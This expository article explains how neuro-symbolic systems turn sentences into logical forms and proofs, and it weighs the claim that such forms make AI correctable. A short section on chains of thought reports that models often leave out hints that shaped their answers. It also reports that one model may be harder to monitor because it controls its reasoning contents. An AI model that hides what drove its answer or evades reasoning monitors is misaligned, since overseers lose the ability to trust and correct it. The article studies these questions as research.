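# Logical Forms as a Route to Inspectable and Editable AI: What They Reveal and What They Hide

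## From sentences to logical forms to proofs

Some AI systems answer questions using formal logic. A translator turns each ordinary sentence into a formula, called its logical form, and a solver derives an answer from these formulas by fixed rules. Today's translators are mostly neural networks, which learn from training examples. Solvers are conventional programs, and those that construct proofs are called provers. The rules and facts a solver reasons from are its rule base, and the record of steps from premises to conclusion is the proof trace. Researchers call systems that combine a neural translator with a solver neuro-symbolic.

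Language models can also reason in prose, writing out their steps before they answer. Their answers do not always follow from those steps, which is one reason *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives for moving the deduction into a solver. A solver's answer does follow from its formulas, and people can read, delete or rewrite those formulas. How much control this gives them depends on the steps from sentence to proof, which a small example can show.

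The example comes from a system that decides whether a social rule of thumb applies to a situation. Chanin and Hunter (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning*, took their rules from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of more than 290,000 short judgements on everyday behaviour that draws on Reddit forums and the Dear Abby advice column, among other places. One of their rules is "It's rude to hang up on someone." Its logical form is:

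`hang-up(H) ∧ ARG2(H,S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H)`

### How to read the formula

A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. Here `hang-up`, `someone` and `BAD` are properties of a single thing, while `ARG2` relates two things. The letters in brackets are the predicate's arguments. `H` and `S` are variables, which can stand for anything, whereas a constant names one particular thing. In this notation variables begin with a capital letter and constants with a small one, though some of the literature does the reverse. The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

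The formula means that if H is an act of hanging up, S fills the role `ARG2` in that act, and S is someone, then H is bad. The name `ARG2` comes from Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that breaks a sentence into a graph of concepts with numbered roles. For hanging up, role 2 is the person at the other end of the line. Because H stands for the act, "bad" describes the act and not the person who hangs up.

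A formula of this shape, with conditions before the arrow and a conclusion after it, is a rule. A fact has no conditions. Pan and colleagues write the fact that Peter's age is 31 as `Age(Peter, 31)`. A query has the same form as a fact, but the solver has to prove it.

Quantifiers state how many things a formula is about. The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, translate "Every student passed some exam" as:

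`∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x,y)))`

Here each student may have passed a different exam. If the ∃ is moved to the front, the formula means that there is one exam that all the students passed. The hang-up rule also has quantifiers, but they are unwritten, and the reader supplies "for every H and every S". Although the English sentence uses "someone", reading it as "for every S" gives the same meaning, because if hanging up on S is bad whoever S is, then an act of hanging up is bad whenever there is someone at the other end.

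Negation, written ¬, means "it is not the case that". Chanin and Hunter's example is "The boy does not go":

`¬∃G (go(G) ∧ ∃B (ARG0(G,B) ∧ boy(B)))`

There is no event of going that has a boy as its subject. The position of the ¬ matters here as well. If it came after `∃G`, the formula would mean only that something is not a boy's going, and almost anything makes that true.

To produce the rule, a standard conversion procedure first yields a formula that begins with "there is something rude", which would mean that somebody actually hung up on somebody. Because a rule of thumb is general, Chanin and Hunter's program drops the "there is" quantifiers and puts an arrow between the action and the verdict. The system recognises only two verdict predicates, `GOOD` and `BAD`, each with or without a negation, so the program then replaces `rude` with `BAD` and loses any distinction between rude and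 wicked.

### Unification

Descriptions of situations go through a simpler conversion. They concern particular things, so the program uses constants where the rule has variables. Suppose that a description happens to use exactly the rule's words, "hanging up on someone". It becomes three facts, with `h1` for the act and `s1` for the person:

`hang-up(h1)`, `ARG2(h1,s1)`, `someone(s1)`

To apply the rule, the prover has to establish that `hang-up(h1)` is an instance of `hang-up(H)`. It does this by unification, which determines whether two formulas can be made identical by filling in their variables. The filling-in is called a substitution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) calls a successful one a unifier. Here the unifier is H = h1. Both formulas may contain variables. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra,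 Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of `p(a,Y)` and `p(X,b)`, which unify with X = a and Y = b. Provers use the most general unifier, which fills in no more than it has to, so that it doesn't restrict later steps unnecessarily.

Exact unification requires predicate names to match character for character, and the number of arguments and any constants must also match. Once a variable receives a value, it keeps that value throughout the formula. In Chanin and Hunter's example, `father(Homer,Bart)` unifies with `father(Homer,Y)`, but `dad(Homer,Y)` unifies with neither.

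### A proof, line by line

Many provers need only one main inference rule, resolution, which J. A. Robinson published in 1965. It derives "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". This works because if q is true, r must hold, and if q is false, p must hold.

To use resolution, the prover first rewrites "if A then B" as the equivalent "not A, or B". With ∨ for "or", the hang-up rule becomes line 1 of the table. The prover then works by refutation, adding the denial of the statement to be proved (line 5) and deriving consequences until two lines directly contradict each other.

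| Line | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬hang-up(H) ∨ ¬ARG2(H,S) ∨ ¬someone(S) ∨ BAD(H) | the rule |
| 2 | hang-up(h1) | fact |
| 3 | ARG2(h1,s1) | fact |
| 4 | someone(s1) | fact |
| 5 | ¬BAD(h1) | denial of the query |
| 6 | ¬hang-up(h1) ∨ ¬ARG2(h1,S) ∨ ¬someone(S) | lines 1 and 5, with H = h1 |
| 7 | ¬ARG2(h1,S) ∨ ¬someone(S) | lines 6 and 2 |
| 8 | ¬someone(s1) | lines 7 and 3, with S = s1 |
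| 9 | (nothing left: contradiction) | lines 8 and 4 |

Line 6 is a typical resolution step. Substituting h1 for H unifies `BAD(H)` in the rule with the atom negated in the denial, `¬BAD(h1)`. The two cancel, leaving the rest of the rule with h1 in place of H. Line 9 is the empty clause, a contradiction, so the denial was false and `BAD(h1)` holds.

The same lines also show backward chaining, which works from the goal to the facts. The goal is `BAD(h1)`. The prover finds a rule whose conclusion unifies with the goal and makes the rule's three conditions its new goals. Each of these matches a fact, which completes the proof. Forward chaining instead starts from the facts and derives what follows from them.

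Larger rule bases can give a prover more than one way to reach a goal. In a small program that Marra and colleagues use, Mary calls if there is an alarm and she hears it, and there is an alarm if there is a burglary or an earthquake. To prove "Mary calls", a prover has to satisfy both conditions of the first rule, but it can establish the alarm through either a burglary or an earthquake. If one fails, it backs up and tries the other. The length of a proof depends a good deal on the order of its steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy solves one small problem twice, in 21 lines with brute-force resolution and in eight with a version that always continues from its latest result.

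Without the fact in line 4, the prover would get stuck at line 8. This would mean only that the rule base can't determine whether the act is fine, not that the act is fine. Systems of this kind therefore often allow three answers: true if the prover can derive the statement, false if it can derive the statement's negation, and uncertain if it can derive neither.

The procedure is sound, meaning that its rules of inference never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This guarantee covers only the deduction, so the proof is still valid if line 1 is a bad rule or line 2 is wrong about what happened.

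Within those limits, the prover can make reasoning much more accurate. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, had language models write logical forms and sent these to Prover9, a widely used prover. When the same models wrote the formulas and then drew the conclusion without a prover, the formulas did not appear to help. On ProofWriter, a set of machine-generated puzzles, GPT-3.5 reasoning in prose fell to chance level once a proof needed two or more steps, but with Prover9 doing the deduction it stayed close to perfect at every depth in the dataset, up to five. Newer models reason far better unaided, but the experiment isolates what the prover contributes.

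### When the words differ

The proof above worked because the situation borrowed the rule's vocabulary. Real descriptions seldom do. Chanin and Hunter's own example of a situation is "Hanging up on my cousin", and its logical form begins:

`hanging(h) ∧ ARG2(h,p) ∧ person(p) ∧ …`

The remaining formulas deal with the family relationship. Any English speaker can tell that the rule applies, but an exact prover can't apply it because only `ARG2` matches. The rule requires `hang-up(h)` and `someone(p)`, while the prover has `hanging(h)` and `person(p)`.

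One remedy is to add bridging rules by hand, such as `hanging(X) → hang-up(X)` and `person(X) → someone(X)`. The proof then goes through as before, two lines longer but still readable. But somebody has to think of every such pair in advance, which is hopeless for hundreds of thousands of rules in free English.

The other remedy uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network learns to represent words or phrases. Training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, and these words often, but not always, have similar meanings. Chanin and Hunter use embeddings from RoBERTa, a language model whose embedding for a word also depends on the sentence around it.

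Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to draw each word as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of graph paper. In a made-up example, "father" points to (4, 3), four squares to the right and three up, and "dad" points to (3, 4). The two arrows are close together, about 16 degrees apart. "Gift" points to (−3, 4), up and to the left, at a right angle to "father".

Cosine similarity turns the angle between two arrows into a number: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, −1 if they point in opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the arrows' matching coordinates, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

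`cos(u,v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (|u| |v|)`

All three arrows have length 5. For "father" and "dad" the result is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96. For "father" and "gift" it is (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0. Dividing by the lengths cancels their effect, so an arrow twice as long in the same direction would score the same. With more than two numbers per word, the sum has more terms.

A prover can use this score to let `dad` match `father` when exact unification would fail. This is called similarity matching, or soft or weak unification. Unlike a bridging rule, it adds no formula to the rule base to link the two words.

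### Three places for a neural network

Such a system can use a neural network at three points. The network can translate sentences into formulas, as in LINC, where a language model writes the formulas and every later step is ordinary logic. It can determine whether two symbols match, as in the Neural Theorem Prover, which Marra and colleagues describe as scoring two unequal symbols by the distance between their embeddings. Or it can determine whether a predicate is true of some raw input, as in DeepProbLog. In Marra and colleagues' version of the alarm program, `burglary(B)` takes a security-camera image as its argument, a network supplies the probability that the image shows a burglary, and the logic program uses that probability in its inference.

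A system can use neural components in more than one position. In Chanin and Hunter's system, a trained network parses the sentences and embeddings match the symbols, with a prover between the two. The network's position matters a lot to anyone trying to find out why the system gave a wrong answer. A mistranslated sentence is visible as a wrong formula. A bad match can join two formulas that are each correct, and a misread image results in a valid proof that relies on a false fact.

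Translation is the oldest of these tasks. Brunello and colleagues recount that early translators used hand-written rules or required people to write in a controlled language, a restricted form of English that a program can parse reliably. Trained neural parsers came next, and then general-purpose language models. In 2023 Pan and colleagues gave a language model the grammar of a symbolic language and a few worked examples, passed its output to one of four solvers according to the type of problem, and returned the solver's error messages to the model for another attempt. Later that year Olausson and colleagues sampled ten translations of each problem and took a majority vote over the prover's answers. With GPT-4, this method answered 98.3% of the ProofWriter puzzles correctly. On FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural English, it scored 72.5%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 reasoning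 in prose, which was not a statistically significant difference.

By October 2026, Brunello and colleagues had reported strong results from frontier reasoning models with simple prompts, at least when someone supplies the predicates and their meanings beforehand. They add that almost nobody has studied how well models choose the predicates themselves.

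## The argument that logical forms make a system correctable

Language models now reason much better on their own, so accuracy is a weaker reason for moving deduction into a solver. The remaining reason is control. People should be able to find the rule behind a bad answer and change it.

Chanin and Hunter wanted this control because their subject was social norms, a field in which language models have picked up racial and gender biases. The opinion that mothers shouldn't work, for example, would be a line that somebody could delete from a rule base, but in a neural network it would be spread over many numerical weights that also do other things. Chanin and Hunter hope that people will vet the rules, trace conclusions back through the inference steps, and "delete or modify any undesirable rules as needed".

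Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for the whole family of neuro-symbolic systems. They write that neural networks are hard to explain, can produce outputs that violate safety constraints, and give experts no easy way to put in what they already know. They also argue from language models' weakness at reasoning. That argument is much weaker now than it was, but their points about control don't depend on it. They acknowledge that when developers use logic only to guide a network's training, the trained network may not obey it, and that networks sometimes learn properties other than the intended ones. They add that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. They think neuro-symbolic methods are probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient.

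Krueger (2022), in the LessWrong post *Cars and Elephants*, compared such methods with attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks. Someone who wants safe transport and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant can either repair the car or study the elephant until they know how to make it predictable. The car represents a system that engineers assemble from modules, probabilistic programs and formal methods. The elephant represents a trained network, which works although nobody designed its parts.

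Krueger argues that if powerful AI can be interpretable without losing too much performance, then simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour, and building those principles in looks more promising than extracting them from a network. Krueger called this argument "handwavy" and doubted that people could fully understand such systems even in principle. One commenter replied that a network's parts might each be understandable while their arrangement was still too intricate for people to have designed. Another, Koen Holtman, supported Krueger by noting that software engineers who need provable safety long ago gave up on proving things about tangled code that merely passes its tests, and instead write programs that are provable from the start.

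### Four properties that can come apart

"Correctable" covers several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

- A system is *inspectable* if a person can see what it used and did to reach an answer.
- It is *auditable* if a person can check, before or after use, whether its rules and answers meet a stated standard.
- It is *debuggable* if a person can trace a wrong answer to a particular faulty part.
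- It is *editable* if a person can change a stored item and get the intended change in behaviour, and no other.

A lookup table that stores a billion questions and their answers would be debuggable and editable, and each answer could be inspected. If one were wrong, anyone could find the entry and correct it without changing any other answer. But nobody could audit the whole table by reading it, because at one entry per second, without sleep, that would take almost 32 years. Chanin and Hunter's source of rules is far smaller, but checking its 290,000 judgements at one per minute would still take more than two years of full-time work.

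Readers of a published mathematical proof can check every line, but they can't see why the author chose its premises. An author who wanted a particular conclusion could have picked premises that lead to it, and every line would still be valid. The same problem arises when a neural translator supplies the premises of a proof trace, because readers can see the premises but not the process that selected them.

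Readable systems can also be hard to debug. A comment on Krueger's follow-up post, *Mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering*, points out that a large codebase with proper labels and comments may still contain bugs and interactions that its engineers never foresaw. This can happen with only two rules. Suppose one rule is that telling the truth is good, and the other is that hurting a friend's feelings is bad. If honest criticism hurts a friend's feelings, the solver proves both `GOOD` and `BAD` of the same act. Both proofs are short and clear, but neither rule is the faulty one, so somebody has to decide which should take priority.

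Some audits don't require inspecting the system that made the decision. Public agencies send people explanations of decisions about them, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes using symbolic reasoning to check whether those explanations are legally adequate. Such a check can expose an unlawful reason, but it can't establish that the decision was actually based on the stated reason.

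Debugging and editing need separate tests, and *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) describes one of each. GPT-4.1 had written a Python program that turns structured data into sentences, and two software engineers studied the code. In the first test, they saw output with one word highlighted and had to identify the line of code that produced that word. They passed if deleting the line made the word disappear. In the second, they had to change the program so that it stopped leaving out facts, and a human evaluator checked for remaining omissions. The second test doesn't fully measure editability, because a change that restored one fact but garbled another sentence could still pass.

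### The five premises

To get from readable formulas to a system that people can inspect, audit, debug and edit, the argument needs five premises.

1. *The answer comes from the logical forms and the solver alone.* Inspection depends on this most directly. Suppose that a language model receives both the user's question and the finished proof, and then writes the reply. It may answer from the question and ignore the proof, in which case the trace is an accurate record of something that settled nothing. Debugging and editing fail too, because repairing a rule can't help if the answer never went through it.

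2. *The forms translate the source faithfully.* Auditing needs this whenever the standard is in ordinary language, as laws and medical guidelines are. Suppose the translator puts the quantifiers of "Every student passed some exam" in the wrong order. The solver will then reason correctly from the wrong rule, and an auditor who reads only the formula has no way to notice. The system is still inspectable, though, and someone who has the sentence next to the formula can find the fault.

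3. *The symbols stand for what a reader takes them to stand for.* Auditing and debugging both rely on this. Suppose that the network that checks camera images in the alarm program in fact responds to anyone moving about in the dark. An auditor will read the burglary rule, approve it, and have approved an alarm for a neighbour who comes home late. A search for the faulty rule will find nothing, since the rules are fine as English speakers understand them. The solver offers no protection, because its proofs would be the same under any consistent renaming of the predicates.

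4. *Editing a form changes behaviour as intended and not otherwise.* This is editability itself, and it doesn't follow from the fact that a rule is easy to delete. Without the hang-up rule, the system may still condemn hanging up because of some other rule about rudeness. Debugging leans on this premise as well, since the natural way to confirm a diagnosis is to change the suspected part and see whether the error goes away. *RuleChef* (2026) presents a system that tests its edits. A language model writes rules from examples and from experts' corrections, the rules then run without the model, and the system measures the effect of each change on held-out data, meaning examples that it did not learn from. That catches side effects only where the held-out examples happen to reveal them.

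5. *People can read the forms well enough to judge them.* All four properties are defined by what a person can do, so all four fail without this premise. It asks for time, which the 290,000 judgements would use up quickly, and for skill. A reviewer who can't read a formula at all will at least ask for help. One who misreads the order of the quantifiers will approve the wrong rule with confidence.

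The solver's soundness does not establish any of these premises, because they are about where the formulas come from, what they mean, what happens to the result, and who can read the formulas.

The first premise is the one developers can come closest to guaranteeing by design. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) aims for models that pass through several checkpoints on the way to an output. People can read each checkpoint, and later computation depends on its value. In Yang's example of a customer-service system handling a refund request, the refund amount is a checkpoint, so the company can check and correct it before any money goes out. Yang argues that a change to a checkpoint must carry through to the later steps because they use its value.

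This establishes the first premise for whatever passes through the checkpoints. It only partly establishes the fourth, because a change that carries through may still have unwanted effects. Yang builds the third and fifth into the definition of a checkpoint, which must be meaningful to humans, but doesn't say how anyone would find out whether it is. Yang's model case is NLProlog, a prover that matches symbols by similarity. Its proof steps are readable, but Yang concedes that the similarity scoring inside each step is opaque.

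### Explanations after the fact

Many methods leave a neural network unchanged and explain its answers afterwards. They commonly remove or change parts of the input, measure how the output changes, and report which parts mattered most. For a refused loan, the report might list the applicant's income and postcode. Chanin and Hunter object that such methods at best hint at which features were influential. The report doesn't give the steps from postcode to refusal, and it contains no stored item that someone could correct. The argument's first premise fails because the network would have given the same answer if nobody had asked for an explanation.

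### Chains of thought

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, has a better claim to be part of the process that produces the answer. The model continues from its own text, so the text can affect the answer, but other things can affect it too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states a condition close to the first premise: the prompt may influence the answer only through the chain of thought. If the prompt also influences the answer directly, the written reasoning may look plausible and even correlate with the answer without being the computation that produced it.

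Researchers look for such shortcuts by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, keeping the cases in which it changed the model's answer, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2025, tests of this kind found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so even the best of them left out the hint in about one case in ten. The exact figures depend on how the responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same responses gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

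A chain of thought can also be hard to use when it leaves nothing out, because the text doesn't show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by cutting a model's reasoning off after it, having the model continue from there 50 times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model looked for a mistake read almost alike. The first made no difference, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. In the resolution proof of the hang-up example, each derived line is labelled with the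 earlier lines it came from.

Some AI developers have settled for a more modest aim. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, accepts that a chain of thought doesn't represent a model's full computation, but argues that for most practical purposes what matters is how much a monitor can learn from it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this advantage fragile and easily lost through future development choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder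 to monitor.

Yang points out that a monitor can reject a chain of thought when it detects a problem, but can't trace the problem to the computation responsible and fix it there. Translating the question into code or logic before solving it avoids this difficulty, but, as Young notes, that approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can put into symbols.

### Analysis of a network's internals

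Mechanistic interpretability is the study of Krueger's elephant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes it as explaining how neural networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. The first premise is no obstacle here, because the internals themselves produce the answer. The hard part is finding out what they mean and how to change them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how widely opinions differ. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for splitting a network's activity into recognisable features. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability.

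Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether reading a network's internals makes it possible to correct its errors. They used 400 short patient cases, of which physicians had labelled 144 as hazardous. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B caught only 65 of these. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. The best correction method pushed the internal activity in the direction typical of correct answers. It repaired 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. Adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder changed nothing.

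The probe's score probably overstates how well the model represented hazard. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only told invented cases from real messages would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

Another arm of the experiment avoids that problem and is closer to the case of logical forms. It used Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that people can read and reset. Basu and colleagues set the concepts associated with each hazard to five different levels. Setting them to zero, which switches them off, worked best, although their names would suggest the opposite. This corrected 17 of 85 misses and spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off randomly chosen concepts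 corrected 26 and spoiled 29, a difference that was not statistically significant. The concepts had readable names from the start, but the names did not help predict what an edit would do. This result may not carry over to logical forms, because both models in the study are small and a layer of concepts is not a rule base with a solver.

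## What a proof trace shows and leaves out

A proof trace from a sound solver guarantees the answer if its premises are true, whatever else the rule base contains and however the solver found the proof. People don't have to trust the solver, because a proof checker, which is a much smaller program, can confirm that each line of the trace follows from the lines it cites. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs a good job for language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they write.

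The guarantee is also useful when the answer is wrong. If every step is valid and the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. If the proof has seven premises, someone looking for the error can check those seven instead of the whole rule base.

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so checking the reasoning only when the answer is wrong will miss some faults. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) translated language models' written reasoning into logic and checked each step with a prover. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both answered one ProofWriter puzzle correctly, but only GPT-4o's steps contained a valid proof. GPT-3.5's steps included two claims that the premises didn't support and one that contradicted them.

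### Finding the false premise

Seven premises are easy to read, but a long proof can have thousands. Shapiro's *Algorithmic Program Debugging* (1983) describes how to find a faulty premise by asking a person about the proof's intermediate conclusions.

Suppose that Dana phones a friend, an answering machine picks up, and Dana puts the phone down without a word. The system concludes that this was bad. It used the hang-up rule and two others:

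1. `hang-up(H) ∧ ARG2(H,S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H)`
2. `ends-call(H) ∧ no-goodbye(H) → hang-up(H)`
3. `answers(S) → someone(S)`

With `h1` for the act and `m1` for the machine, the proof forms a tree in which each conclusion stands above the lines it rests on:

```
BAD(h1)               by rule 1
    hang-up(h1)       by rule 2
        ends-call(h1)     fact
        no-goodbye(h1)    fact
    ARG2(h1,m1)       fact
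    someone(m1)       by rule 3
        answers(m1)       fact
```

Dana objects to the top line, so the debugger takes it to be false and asks about the others.

- Did Dana hang up? Yes. The debugger drops `hang-up(h1)` and the two facts below it.
- Is the machine someone? No. The fault must now be in `someone(m1)` or below it, so the debugger drops everything else.
- Did the machine answer? Yes.

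`someone(m1)` is false although its only condition is true, so rule 3 is wrong. If the last answer had been no, the fact `answers(m1)` would have been wrong instead. The faulty rule would have gone unnoticed if the friend had picked up, because the system would have reached a reasonable verdict through the same steps.

The debugger chose its questions by a strategy that Shapiro called divide and query, which picks the line whose branch contains as many of the remaining lines as possible without exceeding half. The branch at `hang-up(h1)` contains three of the seven lines here, so the debugger asked about that line first. *A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies* (Silva, 2011) puts the worst-case number of questions on the order of b log₂ n, where n is the number of lines in the tree and b is the average number of branches at each line. In Silva's running example, a tree of 27 lines,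 divide and query needs six questions, compared with 12 when working down from the top and 19 when working up from the bottom.

The factor b matters a great deal. If 100 lines form a single chain, each answer removes about half of them and seven questions are enough. If one conclusion rests directly on 99 facts, each "yes" removes only one fact, and the search may need all 99 questions. (Silva's text has these two cases the wrong way round.)

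Even a short list of questions can be too hard to answer. Silva reports that a debugger for the Mercury language, working on a compiler, produced a question more than 1,400 lines long. Divide and query also jumps between unrelated parts of the computation, so each question takes people longer to answer. The fault it finds is real but may not have caused the original complaint, because a proof can contain several faults, and two of them can cancel each other out further up the proof. The method needs somebody who knows whether each intermediate line is true, which in Dana's case means knowing what `someone` is supposed to cover.

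### Countermodels and minimal inconsistent sets

Algorithmic debugging starts from a proof of a false conclusion. When a true conclusion has no proof, the useful evidence is instead a countermodel, a situation in which every premise holds but the conclusion doesn't.

Suppose the translator had used the rule's word for the act of hanging up on a cousin, giving the facts `hang-up(h)`, `ARG2(h,p)` and `person(p)`. The solver still can't prove `BAD(h)`, but it can produce a countermodel, a situation consistent with the facts and rules in which `p` is a person but not `someone`, and `h` is not bad. No English speaker would accept a person who isn't someone, so the countermodel points to the missing bridging rule, `person(X) → someone(X)`. If the countermodel had been an ordinary situation, it would be more likely that the conclusion really doesn't follow. Solvers can't always supply a countermodel,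 because for first-order logic in general, a search for a proof or a countermodel may never end, and a timeout isn't evidence that either exists.

If the premises can't all be true, a refutation prover can prove any query from them. It works by adding the query's negation to the premises and looking for a contradiction, and these premises already contain one. Each step of the resulting trace is valid, but the trace gives no reason to believe the query.

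A minimal inconsistent set shows where the conflict is. It's a group of formulas that can't all be true together, although any one of them could be dropped to restore consistency. The clash over honest criticism of a friend becomes such a set once the rule base has a rule that nothing is both good and bad:

- `tells-truth(c)`
- `hurts-friend(c)`
- `tells-truth(X) → GOOD(X)`
- `hurts-friend(X) → BAD(X)`
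- `¬(GOOD(X) ∧ BAD(X))`

A program can find the five among thousands of formulas by removing one formula at a time and using a solver to check whether the rest are still inconsistent. If they are, the formula isn't needed for the conflict, and the program leaves it out. Otherwise, the program puts it back. One pass through the list, with one solver call per formula, leaves a minimal set. Finding any other conflicts in the rule base takes further searches.

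### Diagnosis in recent systems

These tools are decades old, but language models have created a new use for them, since a model that translates thousands of problems will produce many faulty formulas. When a check fails, either the reasoning was bad or the translator misstated it.

In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors by examining a language model's chain of thought after the model has answered. A second model translates the chain of thought into two separate programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. It translates the text directly for one program, and for the other it first restates each step more strictly to expose unstated assumptions. If the programs make incompatible claims for the same step, or if a small change that still fits the text removes the failure, SymDiag attributes the failure to translation. The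 solver then checks whether each remaining step is consistent with the earlier steps and follows from them. It returns a countermodel for a step that doesn't follow, and the conflicting formulas for a contradiction.

SymDiag achieved an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100 for detecting flawed reasoning in 240 chains of thought that people had checked by hand. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws that are detected. SymDiag beat the alternatives in the study, including a panel of language-model judges, but it still missed many flaws and raised many false alarms.

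The evidence that SymDiag can separate the two kinds of error is weaker. Translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero over three rounds of checking, but Cui and colleagues counted only programs with faulty Prolog syntax, not those that run but misstate the step. The same model also writes both programs, so it can misread a sentence the same way twice, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Zheng and colleagues found that most failures of their step checker came from translation. Their program translates again whenever the prover's verdict contradicts the known answer, which is possible on a test set but not when the answer is unknown.

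Better translation wouldn't show whether the argument's first premise is true either. A proof that passes the check establishes that the answer follows from the proof's premises, but the model may have reached the answer another way.

In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) leave the answer to a solver and focus on tying each formula to its source. In their system, VFR-LLM, a small model translates an ordering puzzle into constraints and must quote the words each one is based on. For example, "The owl is to the right of the crow" should become `before(crow, owl)`. If the model writes `before(owl, crow)` instead, a fixed program can compare the constraint with the quoted words and swap the names. On 120 puzzles, the model Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% alone, 27.5% with a solver, and 93.3% with the comparison and repair step added.

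The quotations alone contributed little. In the version that scored 27.5%, nearly 99% of the model's constraints came with matching source text, but the model had recovered fewer than half of the constraints the puzzles required. It was turning correctly quoted sentences into wrong formulas. The score rose because a program parsed those sentences itself, which is feasible when they all describe positions in a row. Ramírez and Alvarez acknowledge that such repairs can amount to hidden reasoning if nobody can inspect them, and they log each one. The gain also depended on the model. With Gemma 3n, the solver could run every translation, but only 37.5% of the answers were right.

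When Qwen's translation passed every traceability check in this study, the answer was correct 99.1% of the time, and when it didn't, the answer was never correct. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the checks included a comparison with the benchmark's own reference constraints, which don't exist for a new text. So the result mostly confirms that a solver gets the right answer from the right constraints.

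Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) use no reference in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*. They measured how often a solver's error messages help. Two Claude models translated logic problems into formulas 5,020 times, and 1,088 of the translations led to wrong answers. In 957 of these (88%), the formulas ran without producing an error message.

Their system, DRAGO, looks for other signs of trouble using fixed programs rather than a language model. For logic problems, it tests whether the premises are consistent and whether they settle the question. If they don't settle it, DRAGO produces two situations that satisfy the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. For scheduling and similar problems with no solution, it deletes blocks of requirements to find the ones in conflict. A language model then rewrites the formulas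 using this evidence, and DRAGO keeps the new version only if it has fewer problems than the old one and passes further checks.

Across four models and five benchmarks, DRAGO raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over the first translations. It made 1.3% of the correct first translations wrong, compared with 11.8% when a language model reviewed and rewrote its own formulas without the evidence DRAGO uses.

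DRAGO's diagnoses are less precise than these results suggest. On the logic problems, it flagged 95.3% of the wrong translations but also 42.6% of the right ones. Many of these false alarms probably occur because DRAGO counts an unsettled question as a fault, when "uncertain" was the correct answer to more than a third of the problems. The test for keeping a rewrite protects the correct translations, and it stopped 94.6% of the rewrites that would have made one wrong. DRAGO's main blind spot is omission. If the translator leaves out a premise, the remaining formulas may still run without error, and no program that checks only how they run can detect that something is missing.

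Vaccarino and colleagues also found a fault in the English problem descriptions, which none of the programs checked. In half of the 6,172 floor-tile problems in Planetarium, a planning benchmark, the text gave each robot's own name as its position ("The robot is at tile robot1") and reversed the directions between tiles. Both Claude models translated the text as written and failed all 58 of these problems in the sample. After the researchers corrected the English, the models solved 52 and 49 of them.

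### What a valid proof leaves out

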